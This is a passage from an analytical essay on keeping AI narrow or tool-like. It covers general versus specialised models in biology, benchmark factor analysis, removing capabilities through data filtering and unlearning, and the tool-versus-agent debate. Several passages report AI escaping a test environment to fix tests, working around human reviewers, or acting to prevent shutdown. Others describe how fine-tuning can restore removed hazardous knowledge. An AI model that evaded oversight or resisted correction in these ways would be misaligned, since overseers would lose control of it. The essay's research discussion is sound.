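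Supporters of domain limits should worry about how the gap closed. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind by training a general model for biology and gained a few points, while GPT-6 acquired a new biological skill without becoming a biology model. Губайловский, in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками*, reports a similar result for Anthropic's models, which predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins more accurately than specialised networks did. A specialised model's lead may last only until the next general model comes out, and then hospitals and drug makers have less reason to buy the specialised one.

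General-purpose models can also use specialized design programs. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic gave two of its general-purpose models a list of targets, a computing budget and a 16,000-word guide to running a protein-design project. The models researched each target, decided which part of it to bind, installed narrow design programs such as RFdiffusion3, ran them for one or two days and ranked the results. People chose the targets beforehand, made no design decisions while the models worked, and afterwards ordered the proteins and interpreted the measurements.

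Two independent laboratories tested 1,320 of the designs, and 354 (27 percent) bound. The models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results. For one of these targets, 28 of the models' 90 designs bound (31 percent), compared with 9 of 245 (4 percent) in a recent open competition. That is a far better result, although the models had an advantage because their reference material included reports on earlier competitions. When one model worked on 14 targets at once, the computing budget was about $3,600 per target.

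In this experiment a general-purpose model did most of the work that AlphaFold leaves to biologists, using tools that anyone can download. A narrow tool complements its operator, which no longer has to be a person. A rule that permitted narrow systems would therefore protect biologists' work only if it also limited the general-purpose models that can run them. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also excelled at reproducing published biological AI systems from scientific papers.

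### How much science narrow systems can cover

Protein folding suited a narrow system because every problem had the same form and biologists had already solved about 170,000 of them. Weather forecasting is similar, since a system always predicts tomorrow's weather from today's measurements and can be trained on decades of records. Many other scientific problems probably have this form, including predicting the properties of materials and finding tumours in scans, and narrow systems could make large advances in them.

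No database contains thousands of solved examples of working out why a drug failed. A researcher might need to read old trial reports, notice that two hospitals measured the same thing differently, write a program to correct for the difference, and then ask whether the original theory of the disease was wrong. Developers who want AI to help with such work tend to add a language model. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*, for instance, predicts what proteins do by combining a protein model with the general-purpose language model Qwen3, which lets it write out its reasoning for researchers to check.

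Aguirre thinks humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. His Keep The Future Human would still allow general systems up to human level, general systems that only answer questions, and combinations of limited systems under human oversight. Under these rules, biologists could still ask a general model which part of a protein to target and then decide for themselves, but they would lose the convenience of leaving it to work alone for two days.

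For drug design, this loss may be small. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with one year to design the molecule and nine to test it, manufacture it and take it through trials. If biologists with narrow tools cut the design year to a month, they save eleven months. An autonomous agent that finished the design in two days would save only four more weeks. The protein-design experiments all measured binding, which comes near the beginning of those ten years.

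The loss could be much larger if general AI became better than people at choosing what to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they aim at the wrong part of the disease. If AI raised the success rate to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Narrow systems are unlikely to choose well what to test, because the choice depends on many kinds of evidence, such as genetics, animal experiments and earlier trials. General models weren't reliable at it in mid-2026 either. GPT-Rosalind got nearly four in five of the long biological analyses wrong. But general models are improving quickly, and Aguirre's limit would matter most once they could do this work better than any human researcher.

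Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he argues that "almost everyone" will still benefit if people wait until AGI is safe, while a catastrophe can't be undone. This understates the harm of waiting. If the cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year were delayed by five years, three million people would die during the delay. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a manifesto that Albergotti quotes, goes as far as calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

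The comparison depends on the size of the risk as well as the length of the delay. Three million people are about 0.04 percent of the world's eight billion, so waiting would save more lives on average if rushing added more than 0.04 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. If AGI could instead prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, 150 million more people would die during a five-year delay, and rushing would have to add almost 2 percentage points to the risk for waiting to save more lives. Many people who fear losing control of AI put the danger well above that and would accept Aguirre's delay even on the second assumption, though someone who thinks the danger is tiny would not.

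Aguirre's claim is therefore plausible for a policy that keeps general-purpose models and stops them from becoming superhuman and autonomous. It would be much harder to defend for a policy that allowed only systems like AlphaFold. Scientists would keep excellent tools for problems with thousands of solved examples, but they would lose the help with reading, programming and planning that connects those tools to the rest of their work. Microsoft would also lose MAI-DxO, which relies on general-purpose models rather than a narrow medical one.

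## Whether abilities can be separated inside one model

A developer might train a general-purpose model to be weak in chosen domains while still providing help that narrow systems can't. A hospital, for example, could use a model that reads patients' records and writes programs to analyse them but can't break into computers. This is possible only if a model can lose one ability without losing others that its users need.

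### How models' abilities cluster

Students who do well in physics tend to do well in French too. A statistician with a school's marks in twelve subjects could describe most of the differences between students with one overall score for each student. Factor analysis finds such hidden scores, called factors. It measures how closely the marks in each pair of subjects correlate, then looks for a small number of factors that would produce the same pattern. If students who were good at languages were no better than average at science, the method would find at least two factors.

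*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to AI models. It compared the scores of 421 model configurations from a public leaderboard in July 2026 on 12 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. One of these, GDPval, consists of tasks from a range of professions, and another has models do jobs through a computer's command line. The other eight benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

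Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on all the others. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically. The first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation in scores that the benchmarks shared. Zhu had decided in advance to count a factor only if it was stronger than anything likely to turn up in random numbers. Only the first factor passed, so the paid-work benchmarks had no separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four paid-work benchmarks grouped together on one of them, but the three factors were closely related.

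In a second test, which gave a different answer, Zhu predicted models' scores on each paid-work benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, while three factors explained 81 percent. The gain is small but probably not due to chance, so models seem to differ in more than overall ability. But it is weak evidence that paid work needs a special ability, because three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. Zhu found the gain with linear methods, which predicted best, but got the opposite result with decision trees. Both tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

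Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from the assumption that each model has a single level of ability and checked how well it fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise as ability increases. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 percent, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, this formula explained 71 percent of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The companies had probably put their effort into different things.

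In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with more uneven abilities. It scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that the American and British government institutes that tested its hacking had switched off the American models' safeguards. Refusals by those models therefore did not distort the comparison of ability.

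### Why the correlation doesn't settle the question

Abilities would rise together across AI models even if they were quite separate inside each one, because a company that gets more computing power and better data usually improves its models at everything at once. Similarly, large hospitals tend to have both better heart surgery and better cancer care than small ones because they have more money to spend on both, but a hospital could still close its cancer ward without harming its heart patients.

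Zhu's data fit this explanation fairly well. A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of release date from every benchmark reduced the factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the sample is small enough that the true reduction could be zero. But the data would look much the same if newer models were better at everything because they reasoned better. A leaderboard can't distinguish these explanations, since companies enter models they hope will do well on every benchmark. To distinguish them, researchers have to change one model and see which of its abilities change.

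Researchers can use reinforcement learning to test whether two abilities are separate inside a model. During this training, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model marks the answers, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good ones. If practice at chemistry problems also improves the model's programming, the two abilities must share something inside the model.

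Results so far are mixed. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained language models on problems from several domains. Training on other domains improved the models' performance in mathematics, programming and science. It did little for logic puzzles and simulation, in which the model works out what a procedure would produce, unless the models were also trained on those tasks directly. The researchers attribute the difference to the large amount of mathematics, code and science in the models' earlier training, which almost any further training helped them use.

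Abilities can therefore be separated inside one model, but not in the way this strategy needs. Mathematics, programming and science matter much more in skilled work than logic puzzles do, and a developer who left programming out of this stage of training would probably still improve the model's programming by accident. Skills can transfer even between pictures and text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on an earlier Moonshot model, describes how practice on visual tasks raised scores on two text-only tests of knowledge and reasoning.

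Moonshot later trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, on hundreds of domains together, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in all of them. These gains show that a company can add domains without weakening the model in others, so a developer has no technical reason to leave any out. They don't show that any skill transferred between domains, because the model was trained on all of them.

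### Removing medicine from the training data

Data filtering acts earlier than reinforcement learning, when a model first learns from a huge collection of text. The developer removes material about a domain from that text so that the model never learns it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce models that knew biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for subjects such as weapons because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities.

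Earlier researchers had mostly removed whole documents from training data. This wastes useful text, because a long article on farming may contain only two sentences about disease. It can also miss a lot of unwanted text in the documents they keep. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it still learned some French from occasional quotations. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

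The researchers first had to label the medical tokens. They ran sample documents through an existing language model and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to a particular kind of content. They identified 600 features that responded to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count and not only "catheter".

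This procedure took too much computation to run on all of the training text, so they used its results to train a small classifier, which then labelled the full collection. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" might refer to a disease or to a computer program.

Rathi and Radford compared two ways to use the labels. With masking, the new model can still read the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn from the surrounding words, but it may also let the model learn some medicine from context.

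The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on filtered text, and trained others on the complete text for comparison. They tested how well each model predicted medical articles and articles on other subjects. The largest models also took multiple-choice exams and answered health questions that people commonly search for.

On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Models trained with token filtering did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. Their written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the ordinary model's, and included the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

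### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Token removal slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000. Rathi and Radford measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated that an ordinary model could predict it equally well with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the filtered one.

A 7,000-fold reduction in training computation corresponds to shrinking the model from 1.8 billion parameters to about 21 million. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Rathi and Radford increased both together, so the reduction divides each by the square root of 7,000, or about 84. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30, which by the same calculation corresponds to a model of about 330 million parameters.

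| Filtering | Slowdown in learning medicine | Ordinary model that predicts medical text equally well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Whole documents | About 30 | About 330 million parameters |
| Individual tokens | More than 7,000 | About 21 million parameters |

In medicine, the filtered model performs like a model with 21 million parameters trained on 1/84 as much text. In most other subjects, it performs like a model with 1.8 billion. The estimate of a 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than it looks, because 21 million parameters is well below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained, so they probably extended a trend line beyond their data. Still, the trend is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate abilities, because the slowdown from filtering grew with every increase in model size.

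A 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that teaching the model medicine afterwards would take 7,000 times as much computation. A filter does not have to be perfect. Mislabelled tokens made filtering much less effective, but Rathi and Radford could compensate by removing more text, although this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

Filtering also didn't make the models harder to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, models with token removal did so about twice as often as ordinary models, without refusing many other questions. They could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a model to refuse all questions in the removed domain, but would find it hard to allow questions on some topics within it while refusing others.

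### How easily the knowledge comes back

Unlearning is an alternative to filtering in which developers train a model on everything and then try to erase a subject. The usual methods disrupt the model's use of the knowledge without removing it, so anyone who has a copy of the model can restore that use with a little fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection of text.

Filtered models are more resistant. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering out documents on topics related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training by excluding any that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. In the final stage, a gentler version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the list would have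 excluded. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on a test of biological knowledge that made it hard to guess from the answer choices. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand.

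O'Brien and colleagues then supplied the missing facts in the prompt. With the help of a language model, they wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Filtering had removed facts about biology, but the models could still read and use a passage about it.

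This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to confine a general-purpose model to a domain, since many models can now search the web. But the test was easy, because the researchers chose questions that an untrained person could answer from the summary. Practising medicine with a textbook is much harder than finding a sentence in a summary. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right document could also read it without AI, so the model may contribute little.

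Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activity whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Together with filtering, it stopped the models from using the summaries in the prompt, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

### Training a model to be bad at a subject

Filtering removes text about a subject but does nothing to counteract what the model learns about it from other text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of their training text and trained a model on the rest. After every 50 training steps, they also took one reversed step on some of the removed documents, which adjusted the model to predict medical text worse instead of better.

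They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The last column shows how much each method raised error on biology questions before fine-tuning. On the same scale, DETER raised error on medical questions by 4.09 and document filtering raised it by 1.27.

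| Method | Medical text needed to catch up | Increase in error on biology |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million tokens | 0.59 |

DETER needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, with a modest extra loss in biology. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest models to 20 times in the largest. It was weaker on some measures. By the end of the longest fine-tuning runs, DETER models were no worse at medical questions than models with token filtering.

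All four amounts of text are small. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a short novel, and 2.09 million is perhaps 20 such novels. A hospital's collection of medical articles would be many times larger. These results do not necessarily contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models resisted 300 million tokens, because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a model could predict medical articles, which depends partly on learning how such articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer questions about particular facts, which take longer to learn. Neither result shows how much text would turn a filtered model into a competent doctor.

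Filtering training data protects best when the removed knowledge is rare. Someone who wants to restore a model's medical knowledge can download thousands of free articles, but someone who wants the model to help build a weapon may be unable to find the most important instructions.

Developers could even benefit from a filtered model's ability to regain the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users of a filtered model access to a database on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and approved users a complete model. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a company could produce the complete model by training the filtered one further. In principle, a company could use the same method to sell different versions of one model to different professions.

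### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar on a commercial model. It had noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking as training continued. The company attributed this partly to security material in the general training text and partly to security tasks it had included in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

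Moonshot tested the effect on recently discovered flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
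|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with security material | 90.5 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival that anyone can download | 85.7 percent |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but five sixths of the improvement in hacking remained. K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, and would have gained 57.2 without the removal. A criminal with ten flaws to exploit could expect the released model to succeed with about eight of them, compared with nine for the version Moonshot withheld.

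Removing the material did little visible harm to the model's programming ability. The released model scored 65.7 percent on a difficult test of programming agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. The removal also achieved Moonshot's modest stated aim. According to Maier, the company wanted to avoid making freely available models the strongest hackers in the world, and it argued that people who defend old software would benefit from an able model. That is a reasonable release policy, but it falls far short of producing a model that is good at programming and poor at hacking.

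The most likely explanation is that hacking consists largely of ordinary programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, write a test, see why it failed and try again. Programmers do all of this when they repair software. Moonshot's experiment can't prove this, however. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it may have retained security knowledge from K3's original training, and the filter may have missed some material. A company that filtered security material from the beginning might remove more of the hacking ability.

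No published experiment has tested filtering training data for a model as large as K3.1 Pro. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, about 400 times as many as the models O'Brien and colleagues studied. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models got larger, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend might reverse. A very capable model might learn a forbidden skill from the few examples a filter missed, or work it out from a document it found through a search.

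### Subjects and general skills

The experiments succeeded where the unwanted ability was mostly knowledge of a subject. A classifier can recognise text about medicine by its medical words, but it can't recognise planning this way because people plan in cookery books, military histories and emails about moving house. Rathi and Radford note that their method removes tokens that contain medical knowledge, in the hope that these are also the tokens that teach medical ability.

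| Ability | What a developer would have to remove | What else the model would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how a dangerous virus spreads | Text on virology | A little biology |
| Answering medical questions | Medical text | Some biology |
| Breaking into computers | Security material, and probably a lot of ordinary code | Programming |
| Solving unfamiliar problems and carrying out long plans | No identifiable subject | Nearly everything useful |

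Programming falls between a subject and a general skill. Source code looks quite different from prose, so a developer could remove most of it from the training data. But a model such as GPT-Rosalind uses programming to analyse data and operate other software. A medical model that couldn't write code would be much less useful to a hospital.

Suppose a developer wants to sell hospitals a model that can't replace their accountants. It could filter tax law and bookkeeping out of the training data, so the model wouldn't know the tax rates or which forms to file. But the model could still read a long document, notice that two figures disagree, write a program to find the cause and keep going until the totals match, because work on patients' records requires all of these skills. A hospital could then put the tax rules in the prompt or fine-tune the model on old accounts. The model might be a clumsy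 accountant at first, because it wouldn't know which rules to look for. Filtering may therefore delay the replacement of accountants, but it doesn't give them lasting protection.

Stricter filtering would not solve the problem, because a good assistant for accountants needs to know as much about accounting as their replacement would. The same is true of the assistant that helps aircraft mechanics with rare faults. Removing a subject makes a model worse at both complementary and substitutive uses, so filtering can keep AI out of a profession but can't make it help the people who work there.

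Confining each model to one profession would not protect jobs either, because a model that knew only law could replace lawyers. It might still reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since a model without knowledge of finance, weapons and computer security would have fewer ways to gain power on its own. Rathi and Radford suggest, but have not tested, a more direct version in which developers remove material about how researchers test and monitor AI, so that a model knows less about how to deceive them. A model that reasons well might still work out some of the missing information.

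Filtering is therefore a promising defence against misuse that depends on rare knowledge, and possibly a partial defence against loss of control. It is much less suited to preserving demand for human work. A developer who wanted a model to assist accountants well without replacing them would have to leave the model's knowledge intact and limit what it can do without an accountant's approval.

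## Whether tools stay tools

An accountant can keep their job alongside a model with the same expertise if the model needs approval before it files a return or pays a bill. That protection lasts only as long as the approval step, which a programmer can remove in a minute. Since 2012, people who study AI risk have disagreed about whether anyone would leave the step in place.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

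Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that hoped to design superhuman AI with goals that suited humanity. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance that such an AI would lead to disaster above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

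His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program depends on whether the driver follows the route, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

A tool and an agent could share nearly all their code. Both would use the available data to calculate which action produces the most of some quantity. An agent would then carry out that action, while a tool would describe it, its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in almost all software, so Karnofsky expected they could leave out the action in very intelligent systems too.

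One objection was that a system may need to gather more data to score its options well, and gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool could take its data as fixed and report what further data would help. Once experience showed that some of these requests were harmless, programmers could let the system carry them out without human review. The reply is sensible, but it also describes how a tool turns into an agent, because the system would then be acting without approval.

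Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design but denied that it was obviously safe. Google Maps can't score every possible route, so it uses shortcuts to find a good one. Rubik's Cube shows how hard such a search can be. Anyone can count the moves in a solution, but researchers needed about 30 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves and then to find a method that never takes more. A machine that planned better than people would have to do original research of this kind, and the plans it found would depend on its search methods as well as the user's request.

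People would also have trouble checking the plans. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky also gave the example of a machine that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. AlphaFold has since made that prediction much easier to check, though using it means trusting one AI system to check another.

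Requiring the machine to make its plans understandable doesn't solve the problem. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine accurately replies that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The patient understood the whole reply, but it still led to a death that met the request by ending the disease at no cost.

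Present language models would probably not give that answer, because they have learned from human writing what people approve of. Checking is still difficult, though, and Yudkowsky's observation that ordinary software often acts without asking still applies. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver, and a trading program buys shares in microseconds. People notice software that makes suggestions more than software that acts on its own, so history doesn't show that tools are the natural default.

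### Why users prefer agents

Four years later, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would abandon tools even if tools were safe. The essay gives one argument about usefulness and another about learning.

The argument about usefulness is that people seldom want advice for its own sake. A driver wants to reach the destination, and an investor wants a profit, which a tip can't provide if it expires before a person can act on it. Human approval also causes a larger share of the delay as the machine gets faster. Suppose an AI system takes 50 minutes to prepare a report and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If the system becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes 10.5 minutes instead of 60, but it would take only 30 seconds without the check, which now accounts for 95 percent of the time.

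Employing a person to oversee a tool does not guarantee that the person will check its decisions carefully. Gwern notes that the US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough human pilots for its drones, and points to signs that pressure of work was leading the overseers to approve decisions without real scrutiny. Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, affects the world through people who follow its suggestions. If it sends thousands of drivers down the same side street, it can make traffic worse for everyone, although each driver was free to refuse.

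This argument has held up well, but it applies more to some decisions than to others. A hospital considering a new wing, for example, gains little from deciding nine minutes sooner.

### Why agents may learn better

Gwern's second argument would hold even without competition. A system that chooses what to look at, try and ask next can learn more than one given a fixed set of data.

Suppose a chemical kills cells in a dish above some dose between 1 and 1,000 milligrams, and each experiment tests one dose. A system that chooses the doses can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and find the threshold in about ten experiments. A system that receives results for random doses would need roughly a thousand to be as precise. In general, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε is proportional to 1/ε with random data, but only to log(1/ε) when the learner can choose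 the examples.

For some skills, passive data may contain nothing worth learning. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a cup, so a record of its movements contains few or no successes to imitate. The arm can improve if it tries something, measures how close it came and adjusts. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained.

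*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from August 2026, likewise treats agency as a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent. It also traces a distinctive risk to agency, since solving a problem involves choosing and pursuing intermediate goals.

Gwern's essay uses "action" to cover very different things. It includes a network's choice of which words in a sentence to focus on, which affects nobody outside the computer. AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board. Language models also learned an enormous amount from text that people had chosen and written. The argument shows that choosing helps a system learn, but it doesn't show that the system has to act on the world without permission after its training ends.

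A developer could let a system act freely in simulations and then sell it as a tool. The tool's safety would depend on which tendencies remain from that training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective also makes them more driven. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A system that has learned to get around obstacles may also try to get around a slow human reviewer.

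### Drexler's many services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thought both sides pictured advanced AI wrongly. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected it to arrive as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and stops. He called the end point "comprehensive AI services" because the services would include developing whatever new service people wanted.

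His clearest example is a superhuman translator, which might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry but would receive a text, return a translation and stop. Training it for quality and efficiency would penalise it for spending computation on anything else. So a system could know a great deal about the world without pursuing any goal in it.

Drexler applied the same approach to the worry that an AI agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. In his alternative, separate systems model cells, design experiments and criticise each other's proposals, while people allocate the money and approve the trials. Since no single service needs every ability, he saw no compelling reason to build one agent with all of them.

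Drexler also answered the argument that the need for speed will lead people to give machines control. He accepted this for missile defence and share trading, which reward whoever reacts first, but argued that strategy leaves time for people to decide. American nuclear strategy, for instance, took people years to plan, although it provides for retaliation within minutes. A machine that can make excellent strategic decisions can equally well suggest excellent options, so Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority, having little to gain by giving it up.

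Drexler conceded in the report that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody would probably build a general agent unless others prevented it. Services that pass work to one another might also start to act like an agent without anyone intending it.

Language models then weakened part of Drexler's case. He had pictured specialised systems for specialised services, but one model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 review of the report, he still thought the services model fitted reality quite well. But he accepted that general agents looked easier to build than he had supposed and that somebody was likely to build them.

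AI products have largely developed as Drexler described. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services, not a single inscrutable agent. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that "agentic" products organise task-focused behaviour. For example, a company that hires an AI agent for a week to rewrite its billing software is buying a bounded service.

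But a world of bounded services could still have very few human jobs. Drexler expected the services to eventually cover every task that people do. He proposed a way to keep control of AI while it replaces workers, so his proposal does not help someone who relies on human employment to prevent gradual disempowerment.

### How an answering system becomes an agent

The debate began before language models, when turning a tool into an agent seemed to require substantial engineering. Turning a language model into an agent takes four fairly simple parts.

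A basic language model receives text and predicts what comes next. *Agentic Systems*, a university text, describes this as a pure function that takes a prompt and returns a completion. The model keeps no record of the exchange and does nothing until someone sends another prompt.

Next, a programmer adds a loop in which an ordinary program appends the model's answer to the original prompt and sends both back to the model. The model can then continue its earlier work, find a mistake in it or go on to the next part of a plan.

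The third part is access to other software. The programmer tells the model, in plain language, that it can search for trains by writing the word "search" and the name of a city. The model still only produces text, but the surrounding program detects the word, runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt. Programmers can connect email, a bank account or a laboratory robot in the same way.

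The last element is a standing goal, such as getting the user to Lisbon by Friday. The program puts this goal at the top of every prompt and keeps the loop running until the model signals that it has finished. If the first train is full, the model gets an error message and tries another train.

A careful programmer will make the loop pause before each purchase and ask the user to confirm. That pause keeps the system close to a tool, and removing it makes the system an agent without any change to the model's weights.

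*ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) showed that a language model needs little additional training to act as an agent. The model alternated between writing out its reasoning and issuing commands, with only one or two worked examples in its prompt. In a text game about household chores, it succeeded 34 percentage points more often than a system that had trained on the game. In spring 2023, a programmer released Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar loop. It attracted huge interest, although it often repeated steps without making progress.

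Companies have since trained models specifically for long tasks, which is why agents now finish work that Auto-GPT could not. So a developer can make an agent without retraining the model, but making a reliable one may require a lot of training. Once a company has paid for that training, anyone with access to the model can benefit from it by writing a short program.

The model's own advice may also encourage people to remove the pause. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using its owner's resources, which include the AI system itself. If a hospital asks how to shorten its waiting list, the most efficient plan may well be to let the system run the bookings. The system could propose this without any desire for power, because the advice may be correct.

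### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre defines tool AI by what a system lacks, so he does not have to sort every product into tools and agents. He would ban only systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Keep The Future Human treats systems with only one of these properties as the least worrying. An auction bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but weak, and the Go program AlphaGo excels at one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need much more careful management.

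The argument for drawing the line at systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable is that people have a way to stay in control of a system that lacks any one of these properties. A narrow system can't deal with an obstacle outside its field, such as an engineer who has come to switch it off. A system without autonomy acts only on request, and people can outwit a weak one. A system with all three properties could recognize what the engineer was about to do and act to prevent it.

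Adding a loop to a general-purpose model that is already very capable changes only its autonomy, but autonomy is the one property it was missing. The definition therefore has to apply to the whole product, including the software around the model. Aguirre's plan allows composite systems that are highly general and highly capable as a whole, provided that no component comes close to AGI and people can strictly control the system. An agent made from a text predictor and a loop is also a composite system, so whether the plan allows it depends on whether people can strictly control it.

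Aguirre asks that people make the important decisions and that whatever the system does alone come with a guarantee. He defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of some event and "a reason to believe that number". Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, including the average time between failures.

Testing can establish the failure rate only for fairly common failures. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one step per million would therefore require about three million clean trials in conditions like those of real use, and a new version of the model would need new trials. Even one failure per million steps might be too many. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 jobs a day, with 1,000 steps in each, would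 run ten million steps and could expect ten serious failures daily.

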